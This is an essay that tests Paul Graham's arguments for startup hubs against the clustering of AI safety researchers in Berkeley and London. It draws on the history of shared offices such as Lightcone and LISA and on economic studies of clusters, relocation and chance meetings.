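# Concentrated AI safety hubs versus remote work, and Paul Graham's "Why Startup Hubs Work"

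## What does Graham say a hub does?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Many of the people who do it have gathered in Berkeley, London and a few other cities, often in shared offices, so anyone who wants to join them must decide early on whether moving is worth it. A hub is a city or district where unusually many people in one field live and work. Paul Graham, an essayist and investor, makes one of the clearest arguments for moving to a hub, though he writes about startups, by which he means new businesses designed to grow very large. He co-founded Y Combinator, which funds startups at their earliest stage and puts them through a programme of about three months.

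### Failure as the default

Graham (2011) began *Why Startup Hubs Work* by noting that the number of successful startups per head varies by orders of magnitude between American cities. He had come to think that startups die everywhere unless something saves them, so the question is why some survive in places like Silicon Valley. For years he had instead wondered what most towns did to kill their startups.

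Graham thinks hubs work partly through encouragement, because they surround founders with people who treat an unusual ambition as normal and worth attention. He thinks this matters most at the start, when someone who is merely interested in founding a company has to decide to do it. In most towns, people treat a founder as unemployed. People in Silicon Valley are not automatically impressed, but they listen, because they have seen unpromising beginners become billionaires a few years later. Graham grants that this atmosphere draws in many people who should not be founding companies. He accepts this because hardly anyone can tell beforehand who is suited to the work, and the best test is to try it, at least for people who can bear to fail.

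The other part is chance meetings, which are unplanned encounters that turn out to be useful. They help people start companies, and later help them through the disasters that young companies everywhere run into. Their benefits are spread much less evenly than those of encouragement, which reaches everyone in the hub more or less equally, but the best chance meetings help a company more than any amount of encouragement.

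Graham's main example is Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg took his site for college students to Palo Alto for the summer of 2004 and ran into Sean Parker on a suburban street. Parker had started a similar company, knew the investors, and had views ahead of their time on how founders keep control. According to Harvard's student newspaper, the Crimson, Parker needed somewhere to stay, and Zuckerberg invited him into the team's house. So the meeting became useful after the two had lived together, which is much more contact than "chance" suggests. Graham also cites the meeting of Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. He compares it to finding an answer in the shower, when thoughts drift slightly from the previous day's path. Graham thinks Page and Brin were about the right distance apart because they were strangers with a lot in common.

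Graham accepts that startups can succeed outside hubs. In a note, he attributes Wufoo's success in Tampa, Florida, to founders disciplined enough to supply their own morale. In another note, he extends the argument beyond business, writing that most unusual ambitions fail unless the person who has them finds the right sort of community. He gives no example and does not return to the point. This remark makes the essay applicable to research, because planning a career in making AI systems safe is an unusual ambition in most towns. But the remark is also less specific than the rest of the essay, since a community need not be a city.

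### Why numbers matter

Graham argues that encouragement and chance meetings both depend on how many startup people are nearby, for three reasons. First, chance meetings do not happen where people are too thinly spread. In Palo Alto, he ran into eight people he knew from the startup world on a single lunch outing. Second, startups need very different things. Facebook needed Parker, while another company might need a database expert or someone with connections in the film business, and only a large population is likely to contain them all. Third, once enough people care about the same problem, they set the social norms, and an ambition that would look excessive elsewhere starts to look reasonable.

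Graham makes his point about different needs without arithmetic. The figures here are invented, and only illustrate how the chance of finding help rises with the number of people nearby. If each person has a 1% chance of being able to give the particular help you need, the chance that none of *n* people can give it is 0.99^n, so the chance that at least one can is 1 − 0.99^n. The table gives this chance for several community sizes, with a second column for help that only one person in a thousand can give.

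| People nearby | Each has a 1% chance of holding the help | Each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 400 | 98% | 33% |
| 2,000 | almost 100% | 86% |

A hub's returns diminish as it grows. For the more common kind of help, going from 20 people to 200 raises the chance of finding it by almost 70 percentage points, but the next 200 people add fewer than 12, because that help is usually already there. Returns diminish later when the help is rarer, so someone who needs a one-in-a-thousand person still gains a great deal when the hub grows from 400 people to 2,000.

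The formula also treats people as independent of one another, but people in a real hub have often studied at the same universities and worked for the same employers. If the 200 people fell into 20 groups of ten, and everybody in a group knew the same things, the chance would fall from 87% back to 18%. Newcomers also have to meet the people who can help them. A newcomer who met only 20 of the 200 would be back at 18% as well, which is a good reason to care about density as well as headcount.

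Diminishing returns also weaken an argument that Graham has used for nearly twenty years. Graham (2007) was replying to a conference organiser in London who objected to his advice that startups should move to Silicon Valley. He wrote that almost everyone agrees a startup in a small farming town would gain from moving to a hub, and that any argument for London startups staying where they are would also justify the farming town's startups staying. That follows only if each step up in size is worth about the same. On the curve above, a person with 20 useful people nearby has a strong reason to move to a place with 200, but a person who already has 200 may have little reason to move to a place with 400. Graham did allow that other things can outweigh a hub's advantage, such as a family, immigration trouble, an industry centred elsewhere, or a firm offer from a good investor at home.

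### Does research need a city?

In the same 2007 essay, Graham wrote that the quality of the investors may be a startup hub's main advantage. In his 2011 essay he hardly mentions investors and instead emphasises people who help one another expecting nothing in return. Then Graham (2016), in *How to Make Pittsburgh a Startup Hub*, named investors as the one necessary thing Pittsburgh lacked. If money was most of the Valley's advantage all along, the case for research hubs is weaker than the 2011 essay makes it look, except where research funders also favour the people they happen to meet.

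Graham (2008) argued that cities provide an audience and a large pool in which to find one's peers. Mathematicians and physicists need neither, he thought, because only their peers' opinion matters to them and committees can judge ability reliably. A department with the right colleagues is enough for them, even in Los Alamos, New Mexico. He thought a great city helps most in the arts, writing and technology, where talent is harder to judge and people have to find their peers for themselves. Page and Brin don't fit this argument well, since they met at Stanford University.

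AI safety seems to include both kinds of work. A mathematical or experimental project may need only a good team, wherever it is based. Policy work and deciding which problems deserve attention look more like the fields where Graham thought the wider surroundings mattered.

In 2008 Graham also wrote that a great city helps most in the early and middle years of a career, and he thought people could leave once they had found peers and encouragement. The Impressionist painters were born and died all over France, but the years they spent together in Paris made them what they were. He would not bet on online communities replacing cities, because people learn so much from a place by accident, in conversations they overhear. He had tried living in Berkeley and found it "not humming with ambition".

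### The Stockholm talk

The 2011 essay doesn't test these claims, because it doesn't compare startups in the Valley with similar startups elsewhere. It includes Facebook and Google because they succeeded, and leaves out founders who went to Palo Alto and met nobody useful. Graham's opening observation is about successes per head, which depend on both how many people in a city found startups and how many of those startups survive. A city with many founders would therefore rank high even if its startups failed at the ordinary rate. His claim is also hard to refute, because he credits the place when a company succeeds in the Valley but credits the founders when one succeeds in Tampa, as Wufoo did.

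Graham offered a loose comparison in a 2026 talk at a Y Combinator event in Stockholm. Y Combinator's post, which TraeAI reproduces, dates the event to 29 April. The talk came out two weeks later as a podcast episode, *Should you move to Silicon Valley?* (Graham, 2026). The fullest written version is an unofficial, machine-made transcript, *Paul Graham, Founder of Y Combinator, Live from Stockholm* (2026).

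Graham told the Swedish founders that they should go to the centre of their field, at least for a while, and that coming back afterwards was one of the best things they could do for Stockholm. He said that chance meetings matter much more than the lift to morale. Later in the talk he ranked another benefit first, which was seeing famous founders up close and realising that one could match them by working as hard. He said he does not know why unplanned meetings are worth so much more than planned ones, but he offered a few guesses. There may be more of them, so more of the rare valuable ones are unplanned. A planned meeting needs a reason in advance, which may make people too cautious about whom they meet. In unplanned meetings, people may also drop dull conversations after a few sentences and pursue only the promising ones.

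These guesses lead to different advice. If quantity is the explanation, a person could get much of the benefit from anywhere by arranging many more meetings. If the problem is that planned meetings need a reason beforehand, scheduling more of them won't help. As evidence that chance meetings matter, Graham pointed out that biographies of people who did great things are full of them. But biographies are seldom written about people whose chance meetings came to nothing, so they don't show how often such meetings lead to anything.

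Graham then said that startups that go home after Y Combinator are about half as likely as those that stay to become unicorns (private companies valued at $1 billion or more). He didn't give the number of startups or the period this covered, and he immediately told the audience not to be too discouraged.

His first caveat was a selection effect, a difference in results caused by who moves to a hub rather than by what the hub does for them. More confident and determined founders are more likely to settle in another country, and they might have done better anywhere. This alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose, again with invented figures, that determined founders build unicorns 8% of the time and the rest 2% of the time, wherever they live. If two thirds of those who stay are determined, but only one sixth of those who go home, the success rates are 6% and 3%. Founders who went home would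 be half as likely to succeed, even though the Valley helped no one. Distinguishing this effect from a real benefit requires data on similar founders who did and did not move. Independent researchers try to supply it by studying startups that relocate.

Graham's second caveat was that the figure measures valuation, not performance, and investors in the Bay Area pay more. Data on American companies support him. In *SF VCs Claim Non-Bay Area Founders Lack Real Ambition*, Walker found that among Series A rounds (typically a startup's first large round of venture capital) raised in 2025, the 90th-percentile round in the Bay Area was more than twice the size of its equivalent in US cities other than New York. PitchBook's *Differentiating VC Returns by Series Across US Regions* (2026) also notes that valuations at the same stage of funding differ between the Bay Area, Seattle and New York. A unicorn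 is a company valued above a certain amount, so higher prices turn more Bay Area companies into unicorns even if the businesses are no better.

Industry may also matter. Gil (2026), in *Unicorn Market Cap 2026*, estimated that generative AI unicorns gained about $2.2 billion each in value over a year, compared with about $0.4 billion for unicorns outside AI. If the startups that stay are more often AI companies, part of the gap is due to industry rather than location.

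Graham's last consolation was that a founder who does half as well as a billionaire is still very rich. This confuses having half the chance of building a billion-dollar company with being certain to build one worth half as much.

Both groups had been through Y Combinator, so the figure cannot show whether going to a hub helps, which is another limit Graham did not mention. It compares staying with leaving. Taken at face value, it counts against visiting briefly and then going home, which Graham had described as workable in Pittsburgh in 2016 and was recommending again in Stockholm. The figure also groups together founders who went home to very different places. A founder who returns to Stockholm, which has more unicorns per head than any other city outside Silicon Valley (Fortune, 2026), gives up much less than one who returns to a town with no other startups.

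## Why gather AI safety researchers in Berkeley and London?

A search found no AI safety writers who cite Graham's essay by name, but people who want researchers to gather in a few cities reason much as he does. They also argue that researchers should be near the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. According to *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, most of the field's talent is in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington.

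Arguments like Graham's appeared in 2020, when the pandemic had loosened people's ties to Berkeley and the rationalists, a community devoted to better reasoning that overlaps heavily with AI safety, were debating whether to leave. In *Location Discussion Takeaways*, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, recommended staying, despite disliking the Bay Area more than most rationalists there did. One reason was that people are motivated by living near others with the same goals. Another was "serendipitous encounters", for which the post gave one example. Oliver Habryka thought he would very probably not have relaunched LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish, without knowing another rationalist socially. As with Zuckerberg and Parker, the important thing was a lasting acquaintance, and this example too is a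 success chosen in hindsight.

The MIRI employee also preferred big cities because they make it easier to leave an organisation. Someone who leaves a safety organisation in Berkeley can find a well-paid technology job without losing their friends. MIRI was then considering a move to rural New Hampshire, and the employee's household could think of only five rationalists who might follow MIRI there.

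### The shared offices

Much of the contact between safety researchers now happens in co-working spaces, offices shared by people from several organisations and by independent workers. Constellation, a non-profit, runs one in Berkeley. According to a 2026 Constellation job advertisement, *Senior Business Operations Generalist*, the office hosts over 250 people a week and, unlike a conference, lets people build trust over months.

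Philanthropy pays for much of this. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced $3 million for the office in *Constellation — Coworking Space* (2023). People from about 20 organisations worked there at the time, including some of the foundation's own staff. The foundation lists further grants of $3.2 million and $16.75 million, for a total of almost $23 million, some of which paid for research and workshops. Graham's later emphasis on investors therefore applies to AI safety better than one might expect, because researchers at Constellation could run into the people who fund their field.

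FAR.AI, a research non-profit, runs FAR.Labs, also in downtown Berkeley. *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* gives a target of 40 to 50 members and a forecast of breaking even or losing a little money. Mox is a community space and incubator in San Francisco. Its guest programme, described in *Introducing the Mox Guest Program*, is open to staff of partner organisations such as the Alignment Research Center. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023. Its tenants in 2024 included the research organisations Apollo Research and Leap Labs, as well as BlueDot Impact, ARENA and part of MATS, which train newcomers.

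| Office | How people get in | What they pay |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation, Berkeley | Fellowships, an incubator for new organisations, or hosting for selected people and teams | Visiting fellows get housing, travel and weekday meals free |
| FAR.Labs, Berkeley | Individuals and organisations apply | Nothing for up to four weeks, then a fee that covers running costs |
| Mox, San Francisco | Guests come through partner organisations | Nothing for two days a month |
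| LISA, London (2024 terms) | Individuals and organisations apply to LISA's staff and a board that includes its tenants | Nothing for some short visits, then rates that depend on circumstances |

Graham met people he knew in the streets and restaurants of Palo Alto, which anyone can enter, but these offices limit who can come in. LISA's founders planned to give long-term desks mainly to people with a record of good safety research or a convincing reference. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* is for people who already work full-time on AI safety, and it expects them in the office at least three days a week, with no remote option. A newcomer who rents a room in Berkeley without access to such an office may therefore get few of the chance meetings that the city is known for.

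Selection also makes the offices' results hard to interpret. Another job advertisement, Constellation's *Site Operations Lead*, cites dozens of past participants who went on to safety roles at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, government institutes and elsewhere. Constellation chose those people because they were promising, so some of them would have got such jobs anyway.

### London and the frontier labs

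Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who founded LISA, argued for a London hub in 2024. They called London the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. The British government had hosted the first AI safety summit and set up an AI Safety Institute, and officials and researchers worked within half an hour of each other. London also had many researchers and engineers who wanted to work on safety but could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture.

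These arguments support gathering in one city. For a shared office, the founders relied on the claim that researchers are less productive when they work alone. Their examples were small favours that nobody would schedule a week ahead, such as spending ten minutes criticising a colleague's latest idea or helping them install software. Graham's point that startups need very different things also applies here, to the help a researcher needs in a single afternoon.

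Fox and colleagues gave no measurements of how much productivity people lose by working alone. They also concluded that support should go mostly to people who already have mentors or collaborators, or an exceptional record. Under that policy, isolated beginners would be the least likely to get a desk, even though they might gain the most from working around others.

In 2022, *Where would we set up the next EA hubs* had already listed nearness to the labs among the Bay Area's advantages and mentioned DeepMind's office among London's. (EA, or effective altruism, is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI safety.) Living near a lab makes it easier for a researcher to meet the staff, hear what they are working on and get hired, though it does not give access to the lab's unreleased models. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*,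 Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it is much easier to recruit people you already know, because strangers need vetting.

Those friendships can also make independent criticism harder. Transformer, a publication funded mostly by Coefficient Giving, reported that almost every safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners in their own office or at a frontier lab. Its sources thought people mostly handled these ties in good faith, but the ties at least look like conflicts of interest. Some of the ties are also institutional, since Constellation's staff support fellowship programmes for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Being friendly with a large technology company does a startup founder little harm, but it may make a researcher whose job is to find fault with that company's models less willing to do so.

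### A summer in Berkeley

In 2022 an organiser who was new to effective altruism came to Berkeley and wrote a post urging others to spend a summer there. Both of Graham's mechanisms appear throughout the post. The organiser found that living among ambitious people made large projects feel normal, and that people with impressive jobs were often as unsure of themselves as everyone else. The organiser also worked harder than ever before, by choice. Casual conversations were sometimes hugely valuable, including with people the organiser would never have known to contact. Meeting people inside an office also helped, because they could assume that somebody had already vetted the organiser.

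The visitor's best example was learning early, through conversations in Berkeley, that research groups start from incompatible assumptions, so that work on one group's programme could be nearly useless if another group was right. The visitor had not realised this while planning to become a technical researcher, and could easily have spent a long time on MIRI's approach before deciding that it was hopeless. This benefit is real, but part of it comes from poor documentation, and a good written survey of the disagreements would help people anywhere. The visitor guessed that people who stayed away and talked to others influenced by the Bay Area could get less than half of the overall benefit.

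A year later the visitor wrote that the original post had been overconfident, and that much of the benefit had depended on personality, daily habits and access to particular offices. People without those advantages often got much less out of a visit. Perhaps as many people disliked the Bay Area as liked it, partly because of the gender ratio, the sameness of the people and the risk of an echo chamber. The visitor also admitted not having compared Berkeley with London, Oxford or Cambridge. In Berkeley, encouragement seems to have reached people who were sociable and had an office to go to, whereas Graham claims that it reaches everyone in a hub more or less equally.

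One commenter objected that the post would read as a general guide to social climbing if you replaced effective altruism with any other prestigious circle. The visitor replied that networking and useful work were nearly the same for a community organiser, but conceded that they overlapped less for technical researchers. A researcher who spends time learning Berkeley's manners has less time to learn mathematics they might need. Another commenter pointed out that getting ahead through networking shuts out people who support a family or are bad at small talk. A third defended it because it takes skills the movement values. That defence works for organisers, but being good at parties is weak evidence that someone can do research.

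### The Lightcone Offices

The fullest account of such an office is *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), in which Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace explain why they closed theirs and give figures. Lightcone, the team that runs LessWrong, opened the offices in Berkeley in August 2021 and closed them in March 2023. Between 500 and 600 people used them, counting guests and people who came only for parties. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month and staff time about $75,000 a year, for a total of roughly $1.4 million a year. (One commenter arrived at $2.2 million by treating the staff figure as monthly.) A little over 100 people had more or less permanent access, so each place cost up to $14,000 a year. Lightcone paid about one and a half times the rent it needed to, because it wanted a flexible lease while it tested the idea.

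Habryka had justified the offices on the assumption that the community they served was broadly on track to solve important problems. He had stopped believing this, which was a bigger reason for closing them than money. The 2022 collapse of FTX, a fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, strengthened his existing doubts. He also thought that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he would have preferred that none of them existed.

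His other complaint was about conformity. Many safety researchers had told him that they found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley and did better work after leaving, though he did not know whether evidence would support this. He blamed a status hierarchy with high stakes and unclear rules, which made people feel they had to hold certain views to be taken seriously. This got worse after FTX collapsed and there was less money available. He had himself given in to pressure to keep interesting but socially awkward people out of the offices, which he thought was probably a terrible mistake. He also suspected that he was gloomy partly because he simply disliked seeing a community become more professional.

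During the 2020 debate, *One hub or many* had also mentioned frequent complaints about conformity in the Bay Area and questioned whether gathering so many people there had done more good than harm.

Pace's reasons bear more directly on Graham's argument. He thought that few new projects had come out of collaborations in the offices, except between people who already had a long history together. That is poor support for the value of chance meetings, and Pace had every reason to hope for them. He also thought that people had done little to invest in one another, with a few exceptions, such as a series of mathematics talks. And he found it hard to tell who was there for the right reasons. One person he interviewed often could not tell whether newcomers were curious about the research or working out how to get rewarded, because both asked the same questions. But his interviews with 16 people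 who used the offices also revealed good effects he had not known about and left him more hopeful about building something similar later.

A researcher who worked at the offices during a summer training programme learned, by their own estimate, more than three times as fast as they had before, in a place where nobody else worked on the subject. The programme itself may account for some of the difference. The report is also compatible with Habryka's complaint, because someone who talks to dozens of experts every week will quickly learn their views and may also adopt them.

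The people in the offices stayed together after the offices closed. According to one commenter, the resident organisations raised money from the same funders for a new office within weeks. FAR.AI had been one of the three organisations based in the closed offices, and FAR.Labs opened later that year.

Lightcone still believed in meeting in person, and turned a run-down Berkeley hotel into Lighthaven, a venue that mostly hosts conferences and programmes. In a later comment on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, its team said that Lighthaven has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including the team itself, and charges for most things. They thought charging made relationships less sycophantic, since guests who pay have less need to please their host. Events also bring in people from neighbouring communities. If this model works, many people could get much of the benefit of the hub by travelling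 to Berkeley a few times a year. *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?* warns readers against moving there just because they enjoyed a conference.

### How safety research differs from startups

Graham can be generous with encouragement because startups that make nothing people want eventually run out of money. Research has no such test, so a safety project can continue for years as long as a funder finds it promising, and the funder may be relying on the opinion of people who share an office with the researcher. Habryka believed that a substantial fraction of people in the field were mainly trying to make it look respectable. A commenter disagreed and put the share at 10 to 20%, but there was no measure like sales to settle the question.

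As a substitute, LISA's founders proposed that their research fellows meet a research director every two weeks and report on their progress every three months. These checks should catch fellows who are doing nothing, but are less likely to catch a mistake that the director shares.

People unsuited to the work also do more harm to others in research than in startups. When a startup fails, most of the loss falls on its founders and on investors who chose the risk. A weak safety researcher uses grants and experienced mentors' time that could have gone to someone else. Research may also do harm when it succeeds. Habryka guessed that safety researchers' work on training models with human ratings of their answers had removed an obstacle to selling AI products, which drew a great deal of investment into the race to build stronger models. If he was right, a hub that made those researchers more productive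 added to the harm.

Encouragement may also be less necessary than it was, since many people are already willing to try. Transformer reported that applications to MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. Fox and colleagues thought that many strong MATS graduates could not find jobs because too few organisations existed to hire them. If so, encouragement still matters a lot for people who might found an organisation, which is close to what Graham had in mind.

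Another argument for hubs is that a few great successes can make up for many failures, in research as in business. LISA's founders planned to support a variety of ideas because they expected some to fail. But variety only protects a field if the ideas don't all fail together. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten research programmes each have a 10% chance of working. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If they all depend on the same assumption, so that either all ten work or all ten fail, the probability is 10%. A hub that raised each programme's chance to 15%, but also made them all depend on that assumption, would therefore have only a 15% chance of any success, compared with 65% for the independent programmes.

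Real programmes lie between these extremes, and researchers disagree about how much being in Berkeley has led them to converge. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, worried about the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He called the surge misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them.

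## Do hubs and chance meetings improve results?

Most of the praise and complaints about Berkeley come from people describing places they knew. Economists have tested parts of Graham's argument more carefully, though they studied founders, inventors and medical scientists rather than AI safety researchers. As with Graham's figure on unicorns, the main difficulty is selection, and some of the studies deal with it much better than others.

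### Moving to Silicon Valley

*Go West Young Firm*, by the economist Jorge Guzman, tracked American startups over time and found that those that moved to Silicon Valley later did better in funding, patents, products and revenue. According to Civicas' *Why Some Startups Move to the Bay Area (But Most Stay Put)*, movers in a 2018 draft were 3.5 times as likely to raise a large round of venture capital, but the weakest 40% of startups gained nothing.

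Hathaway pointed out in *Startups Move to The Bay Area for Good Reason* that movers were better companies to begin with. Guzman checked for this and found that movers were not already pulling ahead before they moved. The result also survived a test that uses observed differences between startups to judge whether unobserved ones might explain it. These checks work less well against a sudden event that causes both the move and the later success. Civicas mentions the many stories of investors who fund a company only if it relocates. If a startup moves because an investor has just promised it money, the Valley will seem to have raised its funding. Higher revenue is harder to explain this way, although the investment also pays for engineers and salespeople, who can increase revenue.

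The published version of *Go West Young Firm* reports that many moves to other American regions had no effect, and that the startups that gained most went from weak startup regions to strong ones. That fits the diminishing returns one would expect if people move to find help they lack at home. But the amount of local patenting predicted a startup's gains better than either local venture capital or the number of good startups nearby. This fits poorly with Graham's emphasis on being near other startup people.

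Money seems to matter more when startups cross borders. According to the careers site Ivy Exec, Guzman and colleagues found that Israeli startups that moved to the United States raised more money and sold for more, but did not innovate more. In *The Startup Performance Disadvantage in Europe*, Weik found that European startups that moved to the United States innovated more and were bigger when their investors sold their stakes. They also made larger losses and were no more likely to be sold or go public. Weik attributes most of the gains in innovation and size to easier funding.

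Bryan and Guzman found in *Entrepreneurial Migration* that only 6.6% of promising American startups moved to another state in their first five years, and that more left Silicon Valley and Boston than moved in. Estimates of the effect of moving therefore come from a small and unusual group.

### Staying at home in Denmark

*Home sweet home* (Dahl and Sorenson, 2011) seems at first to contradict Guzman. It covers 13,166 new Danish businesses and counts how many of the previous 15 years each founder had lived in the municipality where the business opened. Businesses whose founders had lived there for the average of 6.4 years closed or changed hands at a 9% lower rate than newcomers' businesses, and made about $8,172 more profit a year.

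The two results are compatible, because Dahl and Sorenson compared founders within the same region. Their figure measures the disadvantage of being a newcomer, and a founder who moves to a hub may have that disadvantage and still do better than by staying home. They did not test whether someone from a small town would do better in Copenhagen.

They had their own selection problem, since founders may stay where their contacts are unusually good. They therefore predicted how long each founder had lived in the region from how long the founder's parents had lived there, and used the prediction in place of the actual time. Parents' residence should affect a business only through the founder's own roots. With this method, local founders were still more likely to stay in business for four years. Their advantage in profits shrank and was no longer statistically significant, although the new estimate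 was too imprecise to rule out the original one.

The study counts a sale as an exit, which is a more serious weakness for anyone interested in startups. It treats a founder who sells a company for a fortune after two years the same as one who goes bankrupt. About 70% of the businesses were in services, including shops and cleaning firms, and only 9% were in high-tech industries.

Dahl and Sorenson also explain how a cluster could form even if nobody benefits from being near anyone else. Founders do best when they know both the industry and the region, and they usually learn an industry by working for a firm nearby, so new firms appear near old ones. This could account for some of the differences between cities that led Graham to his theory.

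### Inventors in large clusters

*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) followed 109,846 American inventors and compared the output of those who moved before and after their move. Inventors who moved to a city with many others in their field produced more and better patents. Comparing each inventor with themselves removes fixed differences in talent, but an inventor might still move just as their career was taking off. Moretti therefore made a second estimate based on how firms spread their laboratories across cities, and got a similar result.

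The effect is modest. Route Fifty's *Why U.S. Tech Inventors Are So Highly Clustered* (2019) reports, from an earlier version, that a cluster 10% larger goes with 0.66% more patents a year for each top inventor. If that rate held at every size, doubling a cluster would raise each inventor's output by about 5%, and making it a hundred times larger would raise output by a little over a third. Graham set out to explain differences of orders of magnitude between cities, and this effect is far too small to do so alone.

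Small effects still add up across a country. In the working paper, Moretti calculated that spreading inventors evenly over American cities would cut the number of patents by about 11%. Inventors who now work in small clusters would produce more, but the drop in output from those in large clusters would be greater.

One large employer can account for much of a cluster's benefit. Moretti estimated that Microsoft's presence made computer-science inventors in Seattle more than 8% more productive. The study also examined how the decline of Kodak, the photography company, affected inventors at other firms in Rochester, New York. These inventors had not chosen to leave a large cluster, so any change in their output is harder to attribute to selection.

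Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, and these results do not show why large clusters help. Inventors might learn from chance conversations, or they might find jobs that suit them better.

### Ninety minutes in a room

The effects of meetings are easier to test than the effects of cities, because an experimenter can decide who meets whom. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues did this with 402 researchers, nearly all from Harvard and its hospitals, at events for a programme offering up to $800,000 in medical imaging grants. Applicants had to attend one of three evenings in early 2012. The organisers split each evening's guests at random among four rooms. In each room, half the guests stood beside posters of their ideas for 45 minutes while the other half walked around, and then they swapped.

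Pairs who had been in the same room later applied for a grant together 0.28% of the time, compared with 0.16% for pairs in different rooms on the same evening. This is an increase of about 75% (95% confidence interval 4% to 112%), but only 19 pairs from the same rooms applied together, and about 11 would have done so anyway.

The benefit was concentrated among pairs in the same clinical area, whose rate rose from 0.35% to 0.94%. For other pairs, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. An earlier version, *Collocation and Scientific Collaboration*, also reported larger effects for previous co-authors and for pairs that included a woman, but neither difference was statistically significant in the published analysis. Reviewers scored applications from same-room pairs no higher than the rest, and Boudreau and colleagues did not follow the projects through to publication, so the additional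 collaboration may not have led to better science.

These meetings were only partly accidental. Nobody chose whom to meet, but the organisers chose the subject, invited the guests and set aside the time. The closest the experiment came to chance meetings was a 15-minute break each evening, when people from all four rooms could mingle over refreshments. Attending on the same evening had no significant effect on joint applications. But such a short break is a weak test, and nobody counted the useful chance meetings that these researchers had at work.

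The experiment is still better evidence for arranged introductions than for hubs. The participants already belonged to one of the world's densest medical research communities, but that had not brought the extra pairs together. Information alone doesn't explain the benefit, because everyone received a booklet afterwards with all the participants' posters and contact details. An organiser could hold the same event wherever researchers are willing to travel. Graham thought the need for a reason to meet might limit planned meetings, but assigning people to rooms at random removes that need.

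### Twenty metres

Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied contact closer to everyday chance meetings. They followed 251 startups in a five-floor American co-working building over 30 months. When a room fell vacant, the managers gave it to a company on a waiting list, so startups had little say over their neighbours. The researchers recorded whether each startup began using web software, such as an error-tracking tool, that another startup on the same floor already used.

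Startups within 20 metres of each other were 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt a neighbour's software. Beyond 20 metres, companies on the same floor generally influenced each other no more than companies on different floors. But the effect reappeared at 21 to 30 metres if the shortest route between two offices ran through a shared area such as a kitchen. Neighbours made no difference when there were few products to choose from, which suggests that startups were getting advice on hard choices.

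In a 2022 draft, *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity*, the same researchers called the assignment of offices random. It wasn't entirely random, because the waiting list favoured technology companies and local ones, but they found no sign that similar startups ended up closer together. The larger weakness is that the outcome they measured, adopting a neighbour's web software, may do little for a company. They also found that startups with moderately varied neighbours were more likely to raise seed funding or more than $1 million, but only if they went to the building's Friday lunches. Startups chose whether to go, so the lunches may simply have attracted more outgoing founders.

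Startups learned most from neighbours unlike themselves, but there was weak evidence that dissimilar neighbours were less likely than similar ones to arrive at lunch together. An organiser who seated dissimilar people next to each other might therefore do better than leaving meetings to chance.

If influence fades within a single floor, it seems unlikely to spread across a city. A researcher at FAR.Labs would get little of this benefit from people at Constellation, even though both offices are in Berkeley. An office of 30 well-chosen people in a smaller city might provide just as much benefit, though a large local population would make it easier to find 30 suitable people.

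### Former founders as critics

If Graham is right about encouragement, people who spend time around founders should start more companies. Earlier studies had found that they do, but people who want to start a company also seek out founders, so the founders may not have been the cause. *With a Little Help from My (Random) Friends* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2013) avoided this problem by studying Harvard Business School, which puts each new student in a section of 80 to 95 people who take all their first-year classes together. Staff balanced the sections by gender, nationality, previous industry and many other traits, but not by whether students had founded a company. The share of former founders in a section therefore varied largely by luck, mostly between zero and 10%.

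Lerner and Malmendier studied 5,897 students who graduated between 1997 and 2004 and found the opposite of what Graham's argument predicts. When the share of former founders rose by one standard deviation, or about three percentage points, the share of their classmates who started companies fell from 3.9% to 2.9%. The whole decline came from unsuccessful ventures. The estimated effect on successful ones was slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero.

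Only 26 founders counted as successful, so the study could easily have missed a moderate positive or negative effect on successes. To count, a company had to go public, sell for more than $5 million, or reach 50 employees or $5 million in revenue. Lerner and Malmendier classed everything else as unsuccessful, including any small firm that gave its founder a decent living. They also looked only at ventures started around graduation, so they would have missed a company that a student founded ten years later, inspired by a classmate.

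Lerner and Malmendier think former founders helped classmates recognise bad ideas. It seems less likely that they discouraged entrepreneurship in general, because students with more former founders in their section took just as many entrepreneurship courses. Rates of starting a company also varied 44% less among sections with many former founders than among those with few. Lerner and Malmendier suggest that a larger group of former founders is more likely to include someone who can find the flaw in a given plan.

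At Harvard, students who had already founded companies apparently had some ability to tell which ventures would fail, and they discouraged classmates from starting those without detectably reducing the number of good ones. This weakens Graham's reason for tolerating too many people starting companies, which was that hardly anyone can identify unsuitable founders beforehand. It weakens his claim about social norms less, because only about one student in twenty was a former founder, probably too few to set a section's norms.

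### What carries over to AI safety?

The Harvard imaging experiment is the closest match, because it involved scientists looking for collaborators and money. Suppose 36 safety researchers in one specialism spent 90 minutes together, and their chance of collaborating rose as much as it did for pairs in the same clinical area. Thirty-six people make 630 pairs, so the session would produce three or four extra collaborating pairs. The number would probably be lower among people who already share an office, and newcomers would have more to gain.

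The co-working result plausibly applies to experimental research, where people also choose between unfamiliar tools and can save days by asking someone who has used them. It is less informative about how to choose a research problem. Startups learned most from dissimilar neighbours, so an office that admits only people with similar training and opinions may lose much of the benefit.

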